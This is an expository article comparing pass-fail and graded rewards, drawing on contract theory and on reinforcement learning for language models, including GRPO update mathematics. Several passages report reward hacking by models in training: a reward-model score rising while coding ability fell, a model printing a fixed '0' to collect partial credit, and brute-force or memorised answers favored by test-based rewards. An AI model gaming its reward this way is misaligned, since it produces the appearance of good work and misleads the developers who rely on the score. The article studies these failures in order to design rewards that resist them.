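# Pass-fail versus graded reward signals and the effort they elicit from learners

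## The two kinds of reward and what effort means for a learner

A pass-fail reward has only two values, with the learner receiving the full reward for work that meets a set standard and nothing otherwise. A graded reward has many values and rises with the measured quality of the work. For example, a programming problem might come with ten tests, each of which checks whether the program gives the correct output for one input. A program that passes six tests gets 0 under a pass-fail reward that requires all ten, and 0.6 under a graded reward equal to the share of tests passed. If the programmer fixes a bug and the program now passes seven, the graded reward rises to 0.7 and the pass-fail reward stays at 0. Going from nine tests to ten adds only 0.1 to the graded reward but raises the pass-fail reward from 0 to its full value.

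Employers choose between the same two schemes when they set pay. Suppose a company offers a salesperson either a bonus of €1,000 for selling 100 machines in a quarter or a commission of €10 on every machine. Someone who sells 60 machines gets €600 from the commission but nothing from the bonus. Someone who sells 100 gets €1,000 either way, and after that only the commission pays for selling more. The commission is a piece rate, which means pay in fixed proportion to output, regardless of how long the work takes.

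Economists have long studied whether pass-fail or graded rewards get more work out of people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face the same choice because they train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

### Principals, agents and hidden effort

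In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to design such schemes, the principal is the party that sets the reward, and the agent is the party whose effort the reward is meant to draw out. Here the company is the principal and the salesperson is the agent. Effort means burdensome work that the agent chooses to do, such as making another phone call or driving to a distant customer.

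The principal usually cannot see that effort, only sales, which also depend on luck. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a background text for that year's economics prize, traces the difficulty to the combination of conflicting interests and the principal's imperfect view of the agent's actions. If employees always acted in both parties' interest, a fixed salary would be enough and would spare them the risk of a bad year. Pay for performance is a way of coping when employees do not always act in both parties' interest and cannot be watched closely.

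In 1979, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell separately published an early result that the best contract ties pay to every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. This seems to favour graded rewards, since a pass-fail reward treats a program that passes nine tests the same as one that passes none. But the same body of theory holds that pay should depend less on measured performance when effort is harder to observe, so a finer measure helps only if it reflects effort.

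### How a reward trains a language model

For any given problem, a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. Researchers call the model, seen this way, a policy. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities, and one round of it goes roughly like this:

1. The training program gives the model a problem and samples several complete answers. Each answer is an attempt (papers call it a rollout), and the attempts at one problem form a group.
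2. A program or a second model scores every attempt. The score is the reward.
3. Training compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it less likely. The distance from the average, which many methods also rescale, is the attempt's advantage.

The rounds then repeat with new problems, many thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 by Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason at length from this kind of training. For R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement alone, each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, producing more than five million answers. After its initial training on general text, R1-Zero received no worked solutions to imitate, so nearly all its information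 about what counted as a good answer came from the reward.

The score can come from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for instance by running tests or comparing it with a known result. A reward model is a model that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to score the preferable one higher.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. The strictest verifier almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it recognised only 10.1% of the right ones. The best verifier recognised 68.4% and accepted no wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient cut-off recognised 91.7% of the right answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. The researchers chose these problems partly because they are difficult for verifiers,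 so the verifiers missed more right answers than they would on ordinary exam questions. The reward model's false acceptances are more worrying for training, because a model may learn to produce more of whatever the scorer wrongly accepts.

It is easy to run together the choice between verifier and reward model and the choice between pass-fail and graded. They are separate choices. A verifier that runs ten tests can produce either kind of reward from the same run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the two down exactly. If a problem has K tests, and s_k is 1 when the program passes test k and 0 when it fails, the pass rate is

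r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K.

The pass-fail reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise. The graded reward is r itself, so it gives partial credit for work that completes only part of the task.

Partial credit can increase more with each successive test a program passes. *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models on competitive programming, counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total number of tests, and squares the result. With ten tests, a program that passes the first six and then fails earns 0.36 instead of 0.6. The first test adds 0.01 to the reward, and the last adds 0.19. A program that fails the first test earns nothing, even if it passes the other nine.

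Some rewards combine pass-fail and graded signals. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model to write programs together with proofs that they are correct. The model's reward is a weighted share of the statements that the verifier could prove, plus a large bonus if it proves all of them.

### Why pass-fail verifiers became common in mathematics and code

Shortly before DeepSeek's paper, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the usual name for this approach, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verification function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. Others had already used the idea, but only for mathematics.

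DeepSeek made pass-fail reward famous with its model R1-Zero. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against prepared tests. The supplement to the later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), says that each of the 26,000 mathematics questions earned 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The team left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

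Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models for these tasks because in long training runs they had seen reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one case they document, the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Retraining the reward model to close such gaps also takes computing power and complicates the process. They tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning too, but found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an unfinished argument was on the right track.

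These are good reasons to prefer a verifier to a reward model, but not to prefer pass-fail rewards to graded ones. That choice hardly comes up in mathematics, because there is no obvious way to give partial credit on a problem with one final number. It does come up in code, and developers who chose pass-fail needed a further argument. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that DeepCoder's developers rewarded only programs that passed every sampled test within a time limit, so that the model would not learn tricks such as printing memorised answers to public tests. Mistral made a similar choice for its first reasoning model. In *Magistral* (2025), a program earns 0.1 for correct formatting and the remaining 0.9 only if it passes all 20 tests drawn by the verifier.

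Imitation probably played a part too. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an outside researcher told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning on language models so far that year might have been influenced by R1. In 2026, Li and colleagues described the pass-all-tests reward as the conventional approach for code.

Graded rewards are also used now, including to train large models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), at the data company Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 longer software tasks. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but an attempt that breaks anything that worked before earns 0, even if it satisfies all 12. The reward is therefore graded for new work but pass-fail for keeping the existing software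 working. Failed attempts at such tasks can contain a lot of work for partial credit to reward. When the model, before this training, tried to add features to existing software on a benchmark called DeepSWE, its median failed run still passed 86% of the target tests, yet a pass-fail reward would give that run the same score as an empty file.

### What stands in for a model's effort

"Effort" cannot mean the same thing for a model in training as it does for a person. A salesperson who makes one more call gives up part of an evening for the chance to earn more money, but a model has no free time to give up and no use for money. Researchers can still measure things that resemble effort in some respect. Three of them matter here, and one can rise while another falls.

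**Which problems produce any learning.** If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, no attempt is above or below the average, and training has nothing to reinforce. Under a pass-fail reward, this happens whenever all the attempts fail or all of them pass. Suppose four attempts at the ten-test problem pass two, five, six and six tests. The model learns nothing from them under the pass-fail reward, which is 0 for each, but the graded reward ranks them. The nearest human parallel is a salesperson who stops trying because the target is out of reach, or eases off because they are already sure to meet it.

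Developers who use pass-fail rewards try to avoid such problems. In *Magistral*, Mistral describes how it selected mathematics problems of "goldilocks" difficulty. An older model tried each problem 16 times, and the team dropped the ones it never solved or solved too easily. They then trained a better model on the remaining problems and used it to reassess the difficulty of the whole collection, because filtering with the older model alone would have removed problems that were hard but solvable. The process reduced the collection from about 501,000 problems to 38,000, though it also removed some whose reference answers looked wrong.

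The number of tokens a model uses is the measure of effort closest to hours worked. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a reasoning model writes a long chain of them before it answers. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. The supplement calls this "computational effort". The model came to use more tokens during training, although the accuracy reward did not depend on length.

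Token counts are still only a rough measure of effort. DeepSeek's researchers observed the model overthinking easy questions, using more tokens without getting more done. They also doubled the maximum answer length after step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Some of the growth therefore came from the higher limit, not from the reward alone.

Effort can mean working towards a sound answer instead of guessing or exploiting the scoring. A pass-fail check on a final number gives a lucky guess the same reward as a correct derivation. Partial credit can also be exploited. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small model learned to write programs in the language Lua. Programs that passed all tests earned 1, and programs that ran without an error but gave wrong output earned 0.2. The total reward from 0.2 scores grew faster than the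 total from full solutions, and some programs just printed a fixed string such as "0", whatever the problem was.

That design is extreme, since it rewarded any program that ran, regardless of how many tests it passed. But Li and colleagues find milder forms of the problem when the reward is the pass rate. A crude brute-force program can pass most of the tests, while a program with the right idea and one small mistake can fail most of them. The graded reward then pushes the model towards the brute-force program.

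The main question is which kind of reward gets more useful effort from a learner, and under what conditions the answer changes. It seems to depend on how far the learner starts from the passing bar and how closely the measured quality follows the real quality. For models, the question has to be answered separately for each of the three stand-ins, because a graded reward could easily let a model learn from more problems and also lead it to write more programs that just print "0".

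The most useful studies change only the reward. Li and colleagues do this, using the same starting models, problems and number of training steps under both rewards. Mehta and colleagues report a large gain on DeepSWE, from 31.0% to 43.4%, but this compares their model before and after training with partial credit. A pass-fail reward on the same 1,700 tasks might have done as well.

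## What contract theory says about bonuses at a threshold and proportional pay

The two schemes are easiest to compare when the same worker faces each in turn. Suppose output x is effort e plus noise, meaning luck that averages zero. The burden of effort is e²/2, so each further unit adds more burden than the last. For now, assume the worker cares only about average pay minus this burden.

Under a piece rate of s per unit of output, average pay is s·e. An extra unit of effort earns the worker s and costs e at the margin, so the worker chooses e = s. Neither luck nor skill changes that choice. Someone talented enough to produce three extra units without trying earns 3s more but puts in the same effort as everyone else.

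Now let the employer pay a bonus B if output reaches a bar T, and nothing otherwise. More effort helps only by raising the chance of clearing the bar. That chance rises at the rate f(T − e), where f is the density of the noise: roughly, how likely luck is to land right where a little more effort would decide the matter. The worker's best effort therefore solves

e = B · f(T − e).

With standard normal noise (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1) and a bonus of 2, the solutions are:

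| Bar T | Effort e | Chance of earning the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.09 | 98% |
| 0 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The bar is measured from what the worker would produce on average with no effort, so the four rows can also stand for four workers of different skill who face the same bar. Only the middle two have much reason to work, because the most skilled will almost certainly pass anyway and the least skilled will almost certainly fail. A piece rate of 0.78 would get an effort of 0.78 from all four.

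How close to the threshold a worker must be for the bonus to motivate effort depends on the noise and the size of the bonus. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, effort at T = 1 drops from 0.78 to 0.38, but effort at T = 3 rises from 0.01 to 0.14, because that worker might now pass with some luck. Raising the bonus from 2 to 10 has a much larger effect at T = 3, where the worker's best choice of effort jumps from almost nothing to about 3.5. That effort costs the worker about 6.2, well above the 3.5 it adds to output.

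### What output reveals about effort

So far the employer could choose between only two schemes. Contract theorists usually let the employer choose any pay schedule and then ask what shape the best one has. They also assume that the worker is risk-averse, so uncertain pay is worth less to the worker than its average, and the employer has to make up for the risk with higher pay.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the answer for a worker who chooses between low and high effort. If the employer wants high effort, the best schedule s(x) satisfies

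1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

u′ is the value to the worker of one more euro, which falls as pay rises, so the left-hand side goes up with pay. The densities f_L and f_H give how likely output x is under low and high effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay is therefore higher for outputs that are more typical of high effort relative to low effort. The employer behaves like a statistician inferring what the worker did from the output. Holmström finds this surprising, because in the model the employer already knows that the worker will choose high effort under the contract.

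Under this formula, the best schedule can pay less for higher output. Suppose a business has good years and bad years. An output that is middling for a good year may be strong evidence of slacking, while a somewhat lower output may be excellent for a bad year. The best schedule then pays more for the lower output.

The same reasoning leads to the result on information that the two 1979 papers share. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considers a second signal y that the employer could use alongside output x. Both parties can gain from using y if and only if it carries information about effort that output does not. They cannot gain when the joint density factors as g(x, y)·h(x, a), where a is the worker's action, because effort then affects only output and y adds only noise. The proof assumes that the worker is risk-averse and has a single best level of effort, and that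 collecting the signal costs nothing.

For the program with ten tests, a pass-fail reward would therefore lose nothing if the number of tests passed carried no information about effort beyond whether all ten passed. Holmström gives an example from insurance. Locking the doors makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglars take, so the insured person should pay a fixed deductible after any burglary and the insurer should cover the rest. The deductible is a pass-fail penalty, and no graded penalty can do better in this setting.

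The theorem shows only that a finer signal has some value, which may be tiny. Holmström adds that an employer can improve a contract by sorting a detailed signal into just two classes, and suggests that such contracts are common because they are easier to administer.

### When a threshold is the best contract

There are stronger arguments for thresholds than convenience. The most extreme is in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), written in 1975. The paper gives conditions under which an employer who cannot see effort can do almost as well as one who can. If the noise in output is normally distributed, the employer can do this by paying a fixed wage and imposing a terrible penalty when output falls below a very low threshold.

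Suppose effort can be 0 or 1, and effort 1 costs the worker 0.5. With the bar at 0, a shirker fails half the time and a diligent worker 16% of the time. A penalty of about 1.5 is just enough to make diligence worthwhile, and the diligent worker loses 0.23 on average. If the bar drops to −2, the penalty has to rise to 23, but the diligent worker fails so rarely that the average loss is only 0.03. At −4, the penalty is nearly 16,000 and the average loss is below 0.005. Lowering the bar makes failure stronger evidence of shirking, so the employer rarely penalizes a diligent worker.

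This works only if the employer can make the worker as badly off as it likes, and in practice the law and the worker's savings both limit that. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, but thinks it is too natural to dismiss.

Robert Innes added such a floor to the model in 1990. Under limited liability, the worker's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum, here zero. Suppose also that both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about averages, and that higher output is always stronger evidence of effort. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) explain in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* that the employer then wants to pay only for very high output, because a euro paid there encourages effort most. If the employer also cannot pay out more than the output is worth, the best contract gives the worker all of the output if it is above a bar and nothing if it is below.

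With a bar of 100, a worker who produces 99 gets nothing and one who produces 100 gets 100. This jump gives both sides a reason to manipulate output. The worker at 99 would borrow one unit from a friend, and the employer would gain by destroying a unit when output is 100. Innes therefore also considered contracts in which the employer's share never falls as output rises. The worker's pay can then rise by at most one euro for each additional euro of output, and the best contract is a debt. If the debt is 60, the worker hands over the first 60 and keeps the rest, so an output of 99 pays 39 and an output of 100 pays 40.

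This kind of model can also favor contracts other than debt. Poblete and Spulber (2011) show that debt is best if the return to encouraging effort is greater when luck is good, but a capped bonus is better if the return is greater when luck is bad.

Another argument for thresholds rests on psychology. In 2010 Fabian Herweg, Daniel Müller and Philipp Weinschenk studied a loss-averse worker, for whom earning less than expected hurts more than earning the same amount above expectations pleases. Each performance level at which pay rises gives the worker an incentive to reach it, but also causes disappointment if the worker hoped to reach it and fell short. Both effects grow in proportion to the size of the raise. If the worker values every euro equally apart from these disappointments, the employer should combine all the raises into one, at the level that gives the most incentive relative to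 the disappointment it causes. The worker then gets a single bonus for reaching a threshold, even if the employer can measure performance finely. Ordinary risk aversion weakens the argument, because it gives the employer a reason to spread the raises over several levels.

### Why proportional pay is still attractive

*On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2009) calculates how much profit an employer loses by paying a flat commission instead of using the best contract, when the worker is risk-averse and has no savings. In the benchmark case, the best contract combines a threshold with graded pay. The worker earns nothing until output reaches 1.22, and pay then rises ever more steeply. The worker's effort is 0.863 and the employer's profit is 1.29. Under the best piece rate, the worker receives a quarter of the output, effort is 0.48 and profit is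 0.72, about 56% as much. The gap narrows when effort adds little to output or is very burdensome, and when the worker is only slightly risk-averse.

Those figures are for a worker who chooses effort once, before seeing any results. Salespeople can check their totals every day, so T − e in the bonus formula becomes the distance still to go and changes with every sale. Someone far short of the target near the end of the month, or someone who has already reached it, may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month's bonus. A commission avoids this problem because the next sale always pays the same.

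Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned this observation into a theorem in 1987. In their model, as Holmström describes it, the worker makes one sale or none in each period and can adjust effort to everything that has happened so far. The worker's attitude to risk does not change with wealth, and effort has a cost in money. Under those assumptions the best contract pays a base salary plus the same amount for every sale, whenever it happens, and the worker puts in the same effort throughout. The best commission rate is

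α = 1/(1 + r·σ²·c″),

where r measures the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ shows how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. In the opening example c″ and σ² both equal 1. A worker who is indifferent to risk should then keep the full value of each unit, and chooses an effort of 1. If r is 1, the rate drops to a half, and so does effort.

Another argument for proportional pay needs fewer assumptions about what the worker can do. Gabriel Carroll (2015) considered an employer who knows only some of the worker's options and judges a contract by the worst profit it could lead to. Suppose the employer knows that the worker can produce 100 on average at a personal cost of 20. If the worker is paid half of the output, this option is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to the worker. The worker would choose an unknown option only if it were worth at least 30 too, so average pay is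 at least 30 in either case. The employer keeps the other half, so the employer also earns at least 30. Carroll proved that no contract can guarantee the employer more than the best proportional one. Holmström admires the argument but finds it harder to work with, so far, than the 1987 model. An employer who knows the worker's options well may also have little reason to plan for the worst.

A worker may be able to gamble to reach the threshold. Suppose a salesperson who is offered the €1,000 bonus for selling 100 machines is on course to sell 80, but can drop their regular customers to chase one large order. Doing so would bring their total to 100 with probability 80% and leave it at zero otherwise. Their average sales would still be 80, but their average bonus would rise from nothing to €800. Someone on course for 60 could raise their average bonus to €600 with a similar gamble that succeeds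 60% of the time. A commission of €10 per machine would have paid the same amounts. When workers can gamble like this, the employer who offers the bonus pays as much on average as with the commission, but gets more erratic sales.

Barron and colleagues prove a general version, in which the worker sees how output is developing and can then add any amount of risk that leaves the average unchanged. Wherever a pay schedule curves upwards or jumps, the worker does better by gambling, so the employer can do at least as well with a schedule that removes the incentive to gamble. Innes's employer wanted to concentrate pay on the highest outputs, but gambling rules that out. If the worker is risk-neutral and gambling is no burden, the closest the employer can get is a straight line. For a risk-averse worker, the best schedule may flatten out at high output. If gambling is itself a burden to the worker,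 the best schedule curves upwards a little, but not enough to make gambling worthwhile. Moving sales from one month to another is mathematically equivalent to adding risk.

The best contract depends on which gambles the worker can take. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, also let the worker control risk, but they find that under general conditions the best contract pays a fixed sum if the return exceeds a threshold. Their manager chooses from a restricted family of risks, while the salesperson above can construct any gamble that keeps the average the same. Which assumption is better depends on the job.

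### Letter grades and exact marks

Students usually get no money for their marks, but some care about outranking their classmates. In *Grading exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos ask which grading scheme makes such students work hardest. They find that coarse letter grades often do better than exact marks. When abilities differ widely, coarse grades always do better, and the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top-quality students.

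A class of two students shows why. The strong student scores 80 without working and is equally likely to score 80 or 90 after working. The weak student scores 60 without working and 70 after working. Each gains one point of status for ranking above the other, loses one for ranking below, and gets nothing for a tie.

With exact marks, the strong student always comes first, so neither student has any reason to study. If the grades are instead an A for 85 or more, a B for 65 to 84 and a C below that, the weak student gets a B instead of a C by working. That ties them with the strong student whenever the strong student misses the A. The strong student has an even chance of an A if they work, and an A is now the only way to stay ahead. Both gain half a point of status by working, so both study if they value that gain more than avoiding the effort.

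A pass-fail exam motivates only one of the two students, the strong or the weak. If the pass mark is 65, the strong student passes without working, so only the weak one works. If it is 85, the weak student cannot pass, so only the strong one has a reason to try. If an A starts at 80, the strong student gets it without working, so nobody studies. Coarse grades therefore help only if the cut-offs are in the right places. They also lose this advantage if students value the marks themselves, because each additional mark is then a reward.

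Coarse grades can also change who takes part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, study quality certifiers that report "Pass" instead of an exact score such as "73 out of 100". People of middling quality are more willing to apply when nobody will see their exact score. Because the coarser report covers more people, the public can learn more from it overall. This is a reason to prefer pass-fail grades even if they have no effect on effort.

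### Work that the reward does not measure

All these models have a single kind of effort, but most jobs have several, and the employer can measure some of them much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed this multitasking problem. For example, a salesperson might divide their time between selling, which the employer measures perfectly, and building the firm's reputation, which shows up only in patchy customer feedback. If time spent on one makes the other more burdensome, a strong commission on sales draws effort away from reputation. The employer can respond by also paying for good feedback or by lowering the commission. The best commission is zero if the tasks compete fully for the same hours, reputation is essential, and the employer has no usable measure of it. The salesperson then works for a fixed salary, which makes sense only if people do some work without being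 paid for each unit of it, as the model assumes.

The unmeasured activity can also be pure manipulation. Suppose real and fake sales count equally in the measure, and each kind has the same effort cost as in the opening example. At a commission rate α, the salesperson produces α of each. The real sales are worth α to the employer, and the total effort costs α²/2 + α²/2 = α². The net gain, α − α², is greatest at a rate of one half. It is zero at a rate of 1, which would be the best rate if sales couldn't be faked. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure from sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts made the bank about $2.6 million, and it had to pay $185 million in penalties.

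Both schemes are open to this problem, but a bonus concentrates it near the threshold, where one more sale, real or faked, can decide whether a worker gets the bonus. Someone who is sure to reach the threshold has little reason to chase measured output and can attend to other parts of the job. A low threshold on the measurable part of a job may therefore do less damage to the rest than an uncapped commission, at least for people who clear it easily.

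### Predictions to test

None of these results establishes which kind of reward draws more effort on average. That depends on who is being paid and how far they are from the bar. The models do make more specific predictions, which experiments could contradict:

- Raising a bar should discourage people who were already struggling with it and stir up those who passed easily. In the opening example, moving it from 2 to 3 cuts effort from 0.14 to 0.01, while moving it from −2 to −1 raises effort from 0.09 to 0.33. A piece rate has no bar to move, so people of different skill should respond to it alike, unless effort is harder for some than for others.
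- A less reliable test should weaken a pass-fail reward most for people near the bar, and may strengthen it for those far away.
- News about progress should change effort under a bonus and leave it alone under a piece rate. Under a bonus, people should also shift work between periods.
- Just short of a bar, people should take more risks than they would for a piece rate.
- Stronger rewards for measured work should reduce unmeasured work that competes for the same time, especially among people close to a bar.
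- Replacing exact scores with a few grades should increase effort where people care mainly about rank and the top grade is hard to get. If they care about the score itself, it should reduce effort for anyone who is not near a cut-off.

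## What each reward does inside a training update

A language model trained on a pass-fail reward learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and almost nothing from those it nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Similarly, a worker who has been promised a bonus works hardest when a little more effort is likely to decide the outcome, but the model's pattern follows from the arithmetic of the update rather than from motivation.

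### From rewards to advantages

The most common update rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for R1. The model makes N attempts at a problem and receives the rewards r_1, …, r_N. If m is the average of these rewards and s is their standard deviation, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − m) / s.

For each token in the attempt, training computes a small change to the model that would make that token more likely, then multiplies the change by the attempt's advantage, A_i. All tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so when a solution goes wrong only in its last line, the update also makes its good opening lines less likely.

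Some methods do not divide by s. One is reinforce leave-one-out (RLOO), which Li and colleagues tested alongside GRPO. Its advantage is an attempt's reward minus the average of the other N − 1 rewards. This equals (r_i − m) · N/(N − 1), which with 16 attempts is r_i − m enlarged by about 7%, so apart from this constant factor, RLOO differs from GRPO only in lacking the division.

### Pass-fail rewards and the chance of learning nothing

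Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is p. The average squared reward is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). In a large group, the advantages are therefore

success: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

failure: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p)).

When the model's success rate p is 0.1, a success gets a weight of 3 and a failure gets −0.33. At p = 0.9, a success gets 0.33 and a failure gets −3. Training therefore strongly reinforces successes while they are rare, and mostly discourages failures once successes are common. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes this as a contrast between right and wrong answers whose weights adapt to the model's current success rate.

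Successes make up a share p of the attempts, so their total weight is p · √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). The failures have the same total weight with a minus sign. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same factor for the size of the expected update. This factor peaks at 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and falls to 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. Without the division by s, the factor is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.01. A problem solved 1% of the time therefore gets about 20% of the weight of one solved half the time under GRPO, but only 4% without the division.

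The division also changes the training objective from the success rate p, averaged over problems, to 2·arcsin(√p). This function rises most steeply when p is near 0 or 1, so raising p from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

These formulas are for large groups. In a small group, every attempt may earn the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. All N attempts succeed with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of learning nothing is

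p^N + (1 − p)^N.

The table gives this chance for groups of 16, along with the information per attempt, which is explained below.

| Success rate p | Chance that all 16 attempts agree | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 85% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.01 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, about six groups in seven produce no update. The rest usually contain a single success, which gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. Larger groups help, but a 50% chance of seeing at least one success takes 69 attempts at p = 0.01 and 693 at p = 0.001. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the problems the model solves least often are the most likely to produce no update, which makes it hard for the model to start improving.

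Information theory offers another way to see the problem. The result of a pass-fail check carries, on average,

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit. A check that fails 99% of the time carries 0.08, because its result is rarely a surprise. A share of ten tests passed has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits, if all eleven are equally common. But bits measure only how unpredictable a score is. A random number would carry plenty of them and teach the model nothing.

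Even a group with both successes and failures can teach the wrong lesson. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but contains no example of some rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the chance of any correct answer and τ the chance of the rare kind, the probability is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

If a model is right half the time and finds the rare solution 5% of the time, the chance that a group of attempts produces an update but misses the rare solution is 45% with 2 attempts, 66% with 8 and 19% with 32. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare solution. With mid-sized groups, training tends to reinforce the common solutions, and the rare one can lose probability because all the probabilities must add up to one. When Plyusov and colleagues trained language models with groups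 of 8 instead of 2, single attempts became more accurate on a mathematics test, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, fell. They recovered much of the loss by shrinking the updates from groups with many successes. Partial credit alone would not solve this problem, since all fully correct answers would still earn the same reward.

### Where repeated pass-fail updates lead

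Mroueh also works out what happens when training repeats the update many times. The analysis includes a common addition to the reward, a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. If each round finds the exact best policy for its objective, the odds of success after round n are

p_n/(1 − p_n) = p_0/(1 − p_0) · exp(1/(β·√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε))),

where p_0 is the starting success rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 20%, the success rate jumps to 75%, slips to 72% and settles at about 68%. Mroueh proves that any rate at which the process settles is higher than the starting rate, provided that the starting rate is neither 0 nor 1. A model that starts at exactly 0 stays there, because multiplying odds of zero by anything still gives zero.

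Mroueh then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. Its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but barely changed on the questions it never solved at the start. The theory predicted that pattern but greatly overestimated the gain. With the experiment's β of 0.1, the formula multiplies the starting odds by at least e^20, or nearly 500 million, so almost every question the model could solve at all should have ended close to 100%. Some of the gap is to be expected, because the model was not trained on the test questions. The rest is probably because the theory assumes that each round finds the exact best policy, when in practice each round takes only a few small steps based on a limited sample of attempts.

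### What a graded reward adds to a group of failures

Now consider four programs that pass 90%, 50%, 40% and 20% of a problem's tests. Under a pass-fail reward, all four get 0 and the model learns nothing. Under a graded reward equal to the pass rate, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255, which gives:

| Pass rate | Minus the average | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under RLOO |
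|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 | −0.40 |

If the developer divides every reward by ten, the RLOO advantages become ten times smaller, but the GRPO advantages do not change, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also shrinks by a factor of ten. A developer who uses GRPO therefore can't reduce the influence of partial credit in a group of failures just by making the credit smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies trivial differences. Pass rates of 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47 would produce the same four GRPO advantages as the original pass rates. Li and colleagues suggest that this amplification may be why partial credit sped up early training more under GRPO than under RLOO.

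If a fifth program passes every test, the two rewards push the program at 90% in opposite directions. Pass-fail training gives the new program an advantage of 2 and each of the others −0.5, so it discourages the program at 90% as much as the worst one. Graded training gives advantages of 1.32 to the new program, 0.99 to the program at 90%, and −0.33, −0.66 and −1.32 to the rest, so it reinforces the program at 90% three-quarters as strongly as the correct one.

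Reinforcing a near miss should help if the program needs only a small fix, but not if it is one of the brute-force programs that Li and colleagues warn about. A graded reward therefore helps only if it scores failed programs higher when the model is closer to writing a correct one.

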